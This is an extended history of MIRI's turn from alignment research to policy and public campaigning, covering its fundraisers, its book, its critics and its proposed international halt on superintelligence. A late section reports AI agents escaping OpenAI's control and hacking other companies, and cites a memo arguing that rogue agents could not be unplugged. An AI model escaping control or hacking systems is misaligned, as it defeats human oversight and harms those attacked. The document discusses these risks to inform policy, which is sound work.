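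The essay motivated some readers, one of whom decided to try to solve alignment because of it. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply on LessWrong, granted for the sake of argument that humanity was probably doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival, but objected that the talk of dying was depressing and likely to make people less effective. (In card games, a player's outs are the cards that could still win a losing hand.) Others complained that Yudkowsky had become more pessimistic without explaining why. Two months later he gave more of his reasons in *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022). He argued that training alone cannot align a powerful AGI, because the system will face dangerous problems unlike those it was trained on, that people cannot see into such systems well enough to check them, and that the field was making no meaningful progress on these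 difficulties. He had failed several times to organise the material, and introduced it as a list of "individual rants".

One commenter on the April essay told Bensinger that MIRI seemed to have no coherent strategy, at least for the time being. Bensinger disagreed but accepted that MIRI was overdue for a post on its strategy, which it published 21 months later.

### The case for policy

In October 2023, MIRI announced that Malo Bourgon, its long-serving chief operating officer, had become chief executive. Soares moved from executive director to president, and Yudkowsky became chair of the board. The three men disagreed about which technical research was most promising, so the board gave each of them a budget to fund his own choices. Soares said that morale had been low in recent years and that he had seen few hopeful paths. But he also said that greater awareness of AI had opened new political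 possibilities, and that Bourgon was better placed to use them.

In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo Bourgon (2024) wrote that MIRI thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and MIRI took this as a sign that developers might reach a world-destroying AGI with few or no further algorithmic advances. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was that AGI was nine years away. The mean was 14.6 years, because one researcher answered 52.

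At the same time, MIRI had become more hopeful about politics. In March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote an article for *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, and it was the magazine's most-visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. US Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a forum by asking participants, including Bourgon, for their "p(doom)", their estimated probability of an AI catastrophe. At the start of the year, MIRI had not predicted this much interest.

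MIRI concluded that policy should come first. It sought an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them out of reckless or malicious hands. Communications would support that aim, and research would probably rank below both. If governments were unwilling to impose a halt, MIRI wanted them to build an off switch, meaning the legal and technical capacity to stop a dangerous project, or the whole field, later. It thought this groundwork might matter a great deal if a serious but survivable AI disaster changed people's minds.

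In his *Written statement* (2023) to the senators' forum, Bourgon had already proposed an international coalition whose members would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. The coalition would enforce its rules through computing hardware, because advanced chips are expensive and hard to do without. Congress could begin with a register of where such chips are, who owns them and what they are used for. It could also fund research on how to verify whether a group of chips is being used to develop AI. Bourgon wanted all frontier AI hardware to eventually be kept in a limited number of monitored sites, with no exceptions for governments or militaries.

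MIRI conceded that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work. Its case for policy therefore depended as much on its despair about research as on its new hope for politics. The events of 2023 showed that politicians and the public would listen to warnings about extinction, but they were much weaker evidence that rival governments would agree to stop.

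MIRI said it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence, so a halt would need to end eventually. Soares and Yudkowsky both thought people should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence. They wanted humanity to enhance its intelligence first, for instance by copying human minds into computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted.

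### Disagreement inside and outside MIRI

The update included a dissent from Lisa Thiergart, whom MIRI had recently hired to manage its research. Thiergart agreed that MIRI could help with a short-term push for regulation, but thought research was its greater strength in the longer run. She wanted technical work that would support regulators, such as finding sound measurements to base safety standards on. She thought the debate needed stronger technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, more than it needed philosophical arguments addressed to the public. Over the next one to three years, she expected more from persuading AI companies' leaders and building a scientific consensus than from substantial regulation.

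A commenter on LessWrong thought that MIRI had given up on alignment too early, and estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach, many of them sharing the same basic assumptions. A problem can look hopeless because everyone working on it has the wrong concepts. Physicists in the late nineteenth century, for example, spent decades looking for the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, before Einstein showed that they did not need it. MIRI could not rule out that alignment was a similar case, since Soares did not know why his own project had failed.

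Wei Dai, a computer scientist who had disagreed with MIRI about strategy since at least 2011, also thought it was overconfident. Yudkowsky had written that civilisation would not solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work, partly because it could not tell real progress from fake. Dai pointed out that, if so, policymakers could not tell whether Yudkowsky was right either. He asked why MIRI did not put more weight on other reasons for a pause, such as the damage people might do with AI that obeyed them. He argued that if alignment research seemed to succeed over the next few years, whether or not the success was real, MIRI would lose too much credibility to change its message, and others calling for a pause might lose theirs by association. Dai himself put the chance of losing most of the future's value through failed alignment at about 50%, and thought the chance of losing it was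 about the same even if alignment succeeded. He considered this more than enough to justify a pause.

The LessWrong user orthonormal replied that MIRI should say what it believed, and that people should trust it less if it proved wrong. Bensinger agreed. He added that policymakers did not have to judge exactly how hard alignment was. They could more easily see that nobody had solved it, that experts disagreed on how to, and that many leading researchers saw a serious chance that it would not be solved in time. He also thought a warning about people misusing superintelligence could backfire, because a government that expected to control such a system would want to build it before its enemies did. He noted that Soares did not think the technical problem was extraordinarily hard. Soares was pessimistic because he thought almost nobody was working on its difficult parts.

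These replies give MIRI a good reason to be candid about its own views, though they do less to answer Dai's worry about everyone else. If MIRI is mistaken, it could accept a loss of reputation as fair, but the mistake might also damage the reputations of people who want a pause for different reasons.

### Refusing to bargain

Gretta Duleba, who had become MIRI's communications manager in 2023, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (May 2024) that the objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. She feared that the usual political process would weaken any serious law into an ineffective compromise. She thought governments would pass strong enough laws only if policymakers understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children.

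People had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic and to protect MIRI's credibility by asking for less. She refused for three reasons. Many other organisations already took the pragmatic approach, and some of their staff agreed with MIRI in private while saying something milder in public. She believed audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them. She also thought MIRI was asking for so much that only the full message could motivate people to do it. By 2024 MIRI had made bluntness its policy, although Open Philanthropy had counted undiplomatic communication against it in 2016. Duleba accepted that some people might stop inviting MIRI to meetings. The off switch was a smaller request, but MIRI presented it as preparation for a shutdown and did not offer to settle for it.

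MIRI mainly wanted to reach policymakers and their staff. It also hoped to persuade some of their advisers, particularly those with national security experience, and the general public, whom elected politicians want to please. Duleba did not expect to convince most AI experts, but she wanted to keep arguing with technical readers because they could hold MIRI to a high standard.

Duleba divided MIRI's output into "rock" content, which stays useful for years, and "wave" content, which responds to the news. Someone might move between the two, hearing about MIRI in an interview, reading a book to learn more, and then following MIRI on social media. MIRI decided to start with rock content: a new website, a short book for general readers (published in 2025) and a detailed online reference for arguments too complicated for the book. It would not organise protests or build demonstrations of frightening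 AI, and it hoped to find a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky, whose time and energy were limited. Duleba admitted that MIRI found it hard to measure which channels worked.

Matthew Barnett, a frequent critic of MIRI, wrote the longest early response. He put the chance of human extinction from AI this century below 20% and thought several people at MIRI put it above 80%, at least without a global pause. He objected that MIRI relied on informal arguments and analogies, and rarely made predictions that others could check before the predicted catastrophe. He argued that a theory strong enough to justify shutting down a whole field should also make new predictions about the years before disaster.

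Another reader replied that people can often predict an outcome without predicting the path to it, just as scientists can forecast the climate of 2100 without knowing next month's weather. A third reader pointed out that climate scientists also make forecasts for 2040 and 2070. Similarly, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear on the way. The third reader's objection seems right. It would have been reasonable to expect MIRI to name some events that its theory made more likely than its critics' theories did, though not to predict every step of AI development. The dates in its staff poll on AGI do not help much, because an optimist could give the same ones.

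Another critic attacked Yudkowsky's past forecasts, saying he had expected a small group to write a self-improving AI, dismissed neural networks, and underestimated the importance of computing power. Language models that mostly did what people asked had also turned out easier to make than MIRI's old stories about disobedient genies suggested. Others answered that we may learn little about a future superintelligence from today's chatbots.

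### New teams and an old one

MIRI began hiring for the new strategy early in 2024. The communications team started the year with Bensinger and Duleba and had added three more people by the end of April, according to Mitchell Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* (2025). One of them, Harlan Stewart, revived the newsletter that month and used it to announce a Technical Governance Team, made up of Thiergart and Peter Barnett. MIRI hoped the team would have five to eight people by the end of the year. The team would study how regulation could keep working as AI approached and passed human ability, look for weaknesses in AI companies' safety policies, and advise policymakers. This was close to the research Thiergart had asked for in her dissent.

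The team soon sent comments to several government bodies. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) mentions a response to the Office of Management and Budget on how the government should buy AI. Two papers followed that year, one on ways to verify international agreements on AI development and the other on what tests of AI systems can and cannot do to prevent catastrophes.

MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that its agent foundations researchers, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to work independently. MIRI praised their work but said that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, no longer expected such research to produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a new focus, or hosting it as an independent group that raised its own money under MIRI's charitable status, but decided against both.

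One reader asked what a halt was for if MIRI would not support the research that people were supposed to do during it. Bensinger replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment work and expected to sponsor more. He said its leaders did not have enough hope for agent foundations to keep funding it, although he thought it was good that the research existed. Another reader had drafted an open letter against the decision but changed their mind after talking to the team, because independent researchers could raise their own money, set their own agenda and no longer belong to an organisation that did not believe in their work.

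In August, Abram Demski (2024) wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of work for over a month. He planned to continue his research and asked readers to support him with monthly donations. His plans included work on when an AI can trust a modified version of itself, the question behind MIRI's Löbian obstacle.

Demski also wrote that secret work at MIRI had left him feeling burned out, though he still thought some research should stay private. There had always been an idea at MIRI that a good enough result would lead to something, but he never knew what. He thought secrecy had slowed research considerably by cutting researchers off from feedback. His impression is no more scientific than those Soares had cited in favour of the policy in 2018, but he formed it after the policy had been in force for years.

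### The cancelled fundraiser

MIRI had planned to hold its first fundraiser in five years at the end of 2024, but cancelled it in December because it expected to finish the year with $16 million, enough for just over two years. This was more than it had previously expected, because it spent only about $5.6 million in 2024 and its investments did well. It forecast spending $6.5 million to $7 million in 2025, depending mainly on hiring.

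MIRI did not know whether the donors who had funded alignment research in 2019 would also fund communications and policy. It thought the new case might attract more donors because it was simpler: superintelligence would probably cause a catastrophe if anyone built it too soon, and few scientists were telling policymakers so. If donors did not agree, MIRI would have to scale back its plans drastically. It asked for gifts and expressions of interest over the next few months, partly to find out how much support it had.

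The update listed few achievements, and a reader on the EA Forum asked why donors should choose MIRI over other organisations working on AI risk. A member of the communications team replied that much of the year's effort had gone into hiring, moving to a larger office and preparing projects that MIRI would announce later. The staff member added that MIRI would welcome donations now, but that donors could reasonably wait until it made a proper request for funds the following year.

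## The return to public fundraising, 2025–2026

In December 2025, MIRI asked for $6 million in its first fundraiser for six years. This was almost five times its highest target in 2017, and the money was mainly to pay for public campaigning and policy research.

### The book

MIRI spent much of 2025 on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares published in September (MIRI, 2025). They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and interviews with the two drew millions of views. Its endorsers ranged from the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio to the political strategist Steve Bannon. MIRI acknowledged that journalists were often polarised, with some calling the book a must-read and others dismissing it.

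MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's impact with confidence, but saw promising signs. The news media now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence, and MIRI's staff found friends and strangers better informed. Several members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking. Much of this evidence came from MIRI's own conversations, and people tend to be polite about a book to its authors. MIRI told supporters in March 2026 that the book might not have made the bestseller list without their help, so its ranking partly reflected an organised effort. MIRI planned to hire someone to measure which arguments worked, a task Duleba had admitted in 2024 was difficult.

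The communications team had about seven full-time members, including Yudkowsky and Soares. In 2026 it planned to produce less new material and to help others raise the alarm with their own audiences. The Technical Governance Team had so far asked broad questions, such as whether anyone could monitor the chips used for frontier AI. It would now turn to specific laws and technical measures that politicians could adopt. MIRI also continued to support a small amount of alignment research.

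### Four scenarios and a draft agreement

Unlike donors in 2018, who had to fund research they could not see, donors in 2025 could read much of the governance team's work before they gave. For example, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) described four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and listed about 400 research questions.

Under a "light touch", governments mostly leave AI companies alone. Barnett and Scher thought this could not last, because governments would step in once AI became important to their armies and economies. They also thought companies would probably release powerful models openly, which could help terrorists make biological weapons.

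In a "US national project", the American government races to build advanced AI first and uses its lead to control development everywhere. It would have to stay ahead of its rivals without provoking a war, and align its systems while racing.

Under a "threat of sabotage", countries hold back because they expect rivals to attack their AI projects. This requires security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see what is happening and interfere.

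Barnett and Scher preferred an off switch followed by a halt. They rated each scenario for four dangers, including "lock-in", in which the world gets stuck with a harmful system such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
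| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgements. They appear to describe how dangerous each scenario would be once it existed, so the low ratings for a halt do not include the risk that governments try to agree on one and fail. Barnett and Scher did list difficulty as a drawback and called a halt an incomplete strategy. Learning enough to lift it safely could take decades.

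In late 2025 the team published a detailed proposal for a halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues proposed a coalition led by the United States and China. They estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

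The agreement would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models whose training exceeded the limit, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times the limit.

To enforce the limits, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and inspect how their owners used them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s running continuously would take roughly two to four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a hidden cluster of that size could not quickly train a banned model.

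Better algorithms produce more capable AI from the same number of operations, so limiting chips is not enough. The agreement would also restrict research that advanced AI towards superintelligence or made violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues believed the scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but that new methods could weaken it, so delay makes it less reliable.

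They acknowledged that the agreement would sacrifice some benefits of AI, give up America's lead, impose costs on industry and create some risk of authoritarian abuse, and that the political will for it did not yet exist. But they argued that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, and that a halt would also reduce other dangers such as misuse. This argument partly answers Wei Dai's complaint that MIRI's case for a pause relied too heavily on its confidence that alignment would fail, because a reader can reject the near-certainty in the book's title and still accept the case for the agreement.

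### The target and the result

MIRI wanted two years of reserves, or $16 million at its median 2026 budget of $8 million. It expected to have $10 million at the end of 2025 if it raised nothing. To fill the $6 million gap, it asked donors for $4.4 million and hoped for $1.6 million in matching from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). A stretch target of $10 million would have paid for more hiring and new projects.

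SFF would pay only if donors gave matching amounts by 31 December, so their gifts could bring in money that MIRI would not otherwise get. This had mostly not been true of the matched drives that MIRI gave up in 2015.

The 2025 fundraiser progressed slowly until Christmas. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that donors gave $514,853 before 25 December and $1,287,584 from then on, including $582,427 on the last day. About 350 donors gave $1,802,437 in all, and SFF's match brought the total to $3.4 million, 57% of the target. In January, MIRI had first counted just over $1.6 million in donations, barely enough to secure the full match.

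MIRI called this the strongest fundraising result in its history, but that depends on counting SFF's matching funds. Excluding matching, a similar number of donors gave more during the cryptocurrency boom of December 2017. Cryptocurrency prices were down for much of the last quarter of 2025, which MIRI thought might have reduced donations.

MIRI had not known whether people would fund its new strategy. The 195 new donors outnumbered the 155 returning ones but supplied 38% of the money, giving an average of about $3,500 each, compared with about $7,200 for returning donors. The results show that the new work could attract support, but not how many earlier donors had left because of it, since some might have stopped giving over those six years anyway.

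In January an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to meet the target. Shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main funder of Open Philanthropy, gave $10 million. Together these two gifts were about seven times what the 350 donors had given in total.

MIRI said the fundraiser and the new gifts had "roughly tripled" its reserves. Adding them to the $10 million it had expected to hold gives $26.3 million, about 2.6 times that amount. MIRI's *Financial Statements* for 2025 suggest a similar total. They show $12.1 million in financial assets at the end of the year, and the grant income they record is too small to include the SFF match. Adding the match and the two later gifts gives about $26.6 million. "Roughly tripled" therefore somewhat overstated the increase, even before subtracting what MIRI spent in early 2026. MIRI still had enough for more than three years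 at its median budget.

### What donors wanted to know

When MIRI posted its appeal on the EA Forum, one reader asked for a list of its outputs and spending over several years. The reader suggested MIRI could describe even secret projects in general terms, for instance by giving the hours staff had worked on them.

A MIRI employee replied that people overestimated how much MIRI had kept secret, and that secrecy was not why it published no complete list. MIRI wanted the freedom to try unusual projects, each with a small chance of success, without justifying each in detail. The employee thought this suited some donors, and that those who wanted to buy a specific, measurable product should give less to MIRI.

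The reader was not satisfied, objecting that other charities also changed direction and ran varied projects but still had to explain to donors what had worked. The reader asked why a rational funder should choose MIRI over those charities, which projects had failed, and what the record showed about the team's competence.

The employee answered personally, not for MIRI, and considered agent foundations and the book clear successes. The employee thought a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The employee also thought MIRI's staff were fairly good at estimating a project's chance of success, but could not offer comparisons that would help an outsider judge future plans.

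Donors could have checked the claim about estimates if MIRI had published the estimates with the results. MIRI had stopped publishing predictions about its research after 2018 because of secrecy, but its new work was mostly public.

Another critic, quoting Clara Collier's review of the book in *Asterisk*, questioned MIRI's understanding of AI. The critic argued that Yudkowsky formed his theory when he expected people to write AI programs by hand, then reached the same conclusions about neural networks. Collier had pointed out that modern systems learn from human writing, which might give them some human values.

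The employee, again speaking personally, replied that Yudkowsky's fears had never depended on how people built a superintelligence. A chess player can be confident that a strong program will win without predicting its moves. The employee added that neural networks made matters worse because their developers do not understand them. A third reader objected that even if superintelligence would be hard to make safe, it does not follow that it would probably kill everyone. The chess comparison does not show that it would, because a chess program is built to beat its opponent, while people disagree about whether a superintelligence would oppose humanity at all.

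### Donors and spending

MIRI counts 4,872 contributors over its history but has depended heavily on a few of them. In its *Top Contributors* list, updated in April 2026, the largest named donor is Open Philanthropy, which gave $15.9 million, about $14.6 million of it in grants from 2016 to 2020. Vitalik Buterin had given $5.4 million, SFF $3.4 million, and Jaan Tallinn and the Thiel Foundation about $1.6 million each.

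The list includes only donors who want recognition. The anonymous cryptocurrency investor, who gave about $16.6 million in 2017 and 2021, would otherwise rank first. Moskovitz is also missing, although his $10 million gift would put him ahead of Buterin.

MIRI's accounts show a rapid shift in spending from research to outreach. Spending on outreach rose from $1.8 million in 2024 to $3.8 million in 2025, while spending on research, which includes most of the governance work, fell from $3.2 million to $1.8 million. Advertising spending rose from $250 to $350,309. The book brought in most of the $377,593 that MIRI earned from sales and royalties, but MIRI said the book had cost far more to produce and promote than it earned. In the notes to the accounts, MIRI still describes its work as studying the "mathematical underpinnings of intelligent behavior".

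MIRI spent $7.7 million in 2025, more than the $7.1 million it had estimated in December. It received about $2.3 million in contributions and grants and made $1.8 million from its investments. Its net assets fell from $19.7 million at the end of 2023 to $12.4 million at the end of 2025. MIRI had been spending largely from earlier gifts, so without new support it would have had to cut back within about two years.

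### A larger campaign

The new money let MIRI expand. By March 2026 its communications team had grown from 5 people to 13. MIRI's June newsletter, *Announcing: AI StopWatch*, introduced a daily news service. This was the "wave" content that Duleba had postponed in 2024. StopWatch also covers jobs, robots and privacy, because MIRI hopes that readers who come for those subjects will become more willing to consider its views on extinction.

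In the same newsletter, MIRI pointed to its article in *The Hill*, which called on the US government to lead a global halt. MIRI had also written plain summaries of the four scenarios and the draft agreement. Anthropic had just said that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI. MIRI urged readers to ask their political representatives for an international halt. Anthropic's position was closer to MIRI's off switch than to its call for a halt, since Anthropic supported having the option without calling for anyone to use it.

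Public concern rose sharply in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, noted that better-known researchers had given similar warnings with less effect. He thought the post was well timed because the public had already turned against data centres, and that it may also have spread partly because so many people were already sharing it. He did not mention MIRI or its book. His account is a reason to be cautious about crediting MIRI with the change, though its campaign may have helped make the public receptive.

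A week later, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reviewed the year since the book came out. It described AI agents that had escaped OpenAI's control and hacked other companies over the summer. MIRI gave away 1,000 electronic copies of the book to mark the anniversary.

Aaron Scher then wrote a policy statement, which Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on behalf of MIRI. Scher noted that MIRI had warned of extinction for more than two decades, but the danger had only recently become known in the policy world. MIRI followed this with a newsletter, "Meeting the moment", which said the global conversation on AI had begun. It cited as evidence Coxon's resignation, the rogue AI incidents, and calls from company heads and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown.

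In November MIRI launched an advertising campaign with the agency Don't Panic, and planned to show its video in cinemas and put up outdoor advertisements in New York. In *rcc's Shortform*, the LessWrong user rcc (2026) welcomed the spending but doubted that the video would persuade newcomers, because it did not say what superintelligence is or why it might kill people. rcc thought viewers would learn mainly that extinction is bad, which they already believed. Another reader thought the advertisement was fine because many people already distrusted AI companies.

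MIRI's next memo argued that AI agents would soon be able to operate without human help, so a company or government could not simply unplug one that went rogue. As of 3 December 2026, the latest posts on MIRI's blog did not announce a winter fundraiser. If MIRI spent the $8 million it had projected for the year and received no further gifts, it would enter 2027 with about $18 million, enough for a little over two years at that rate.
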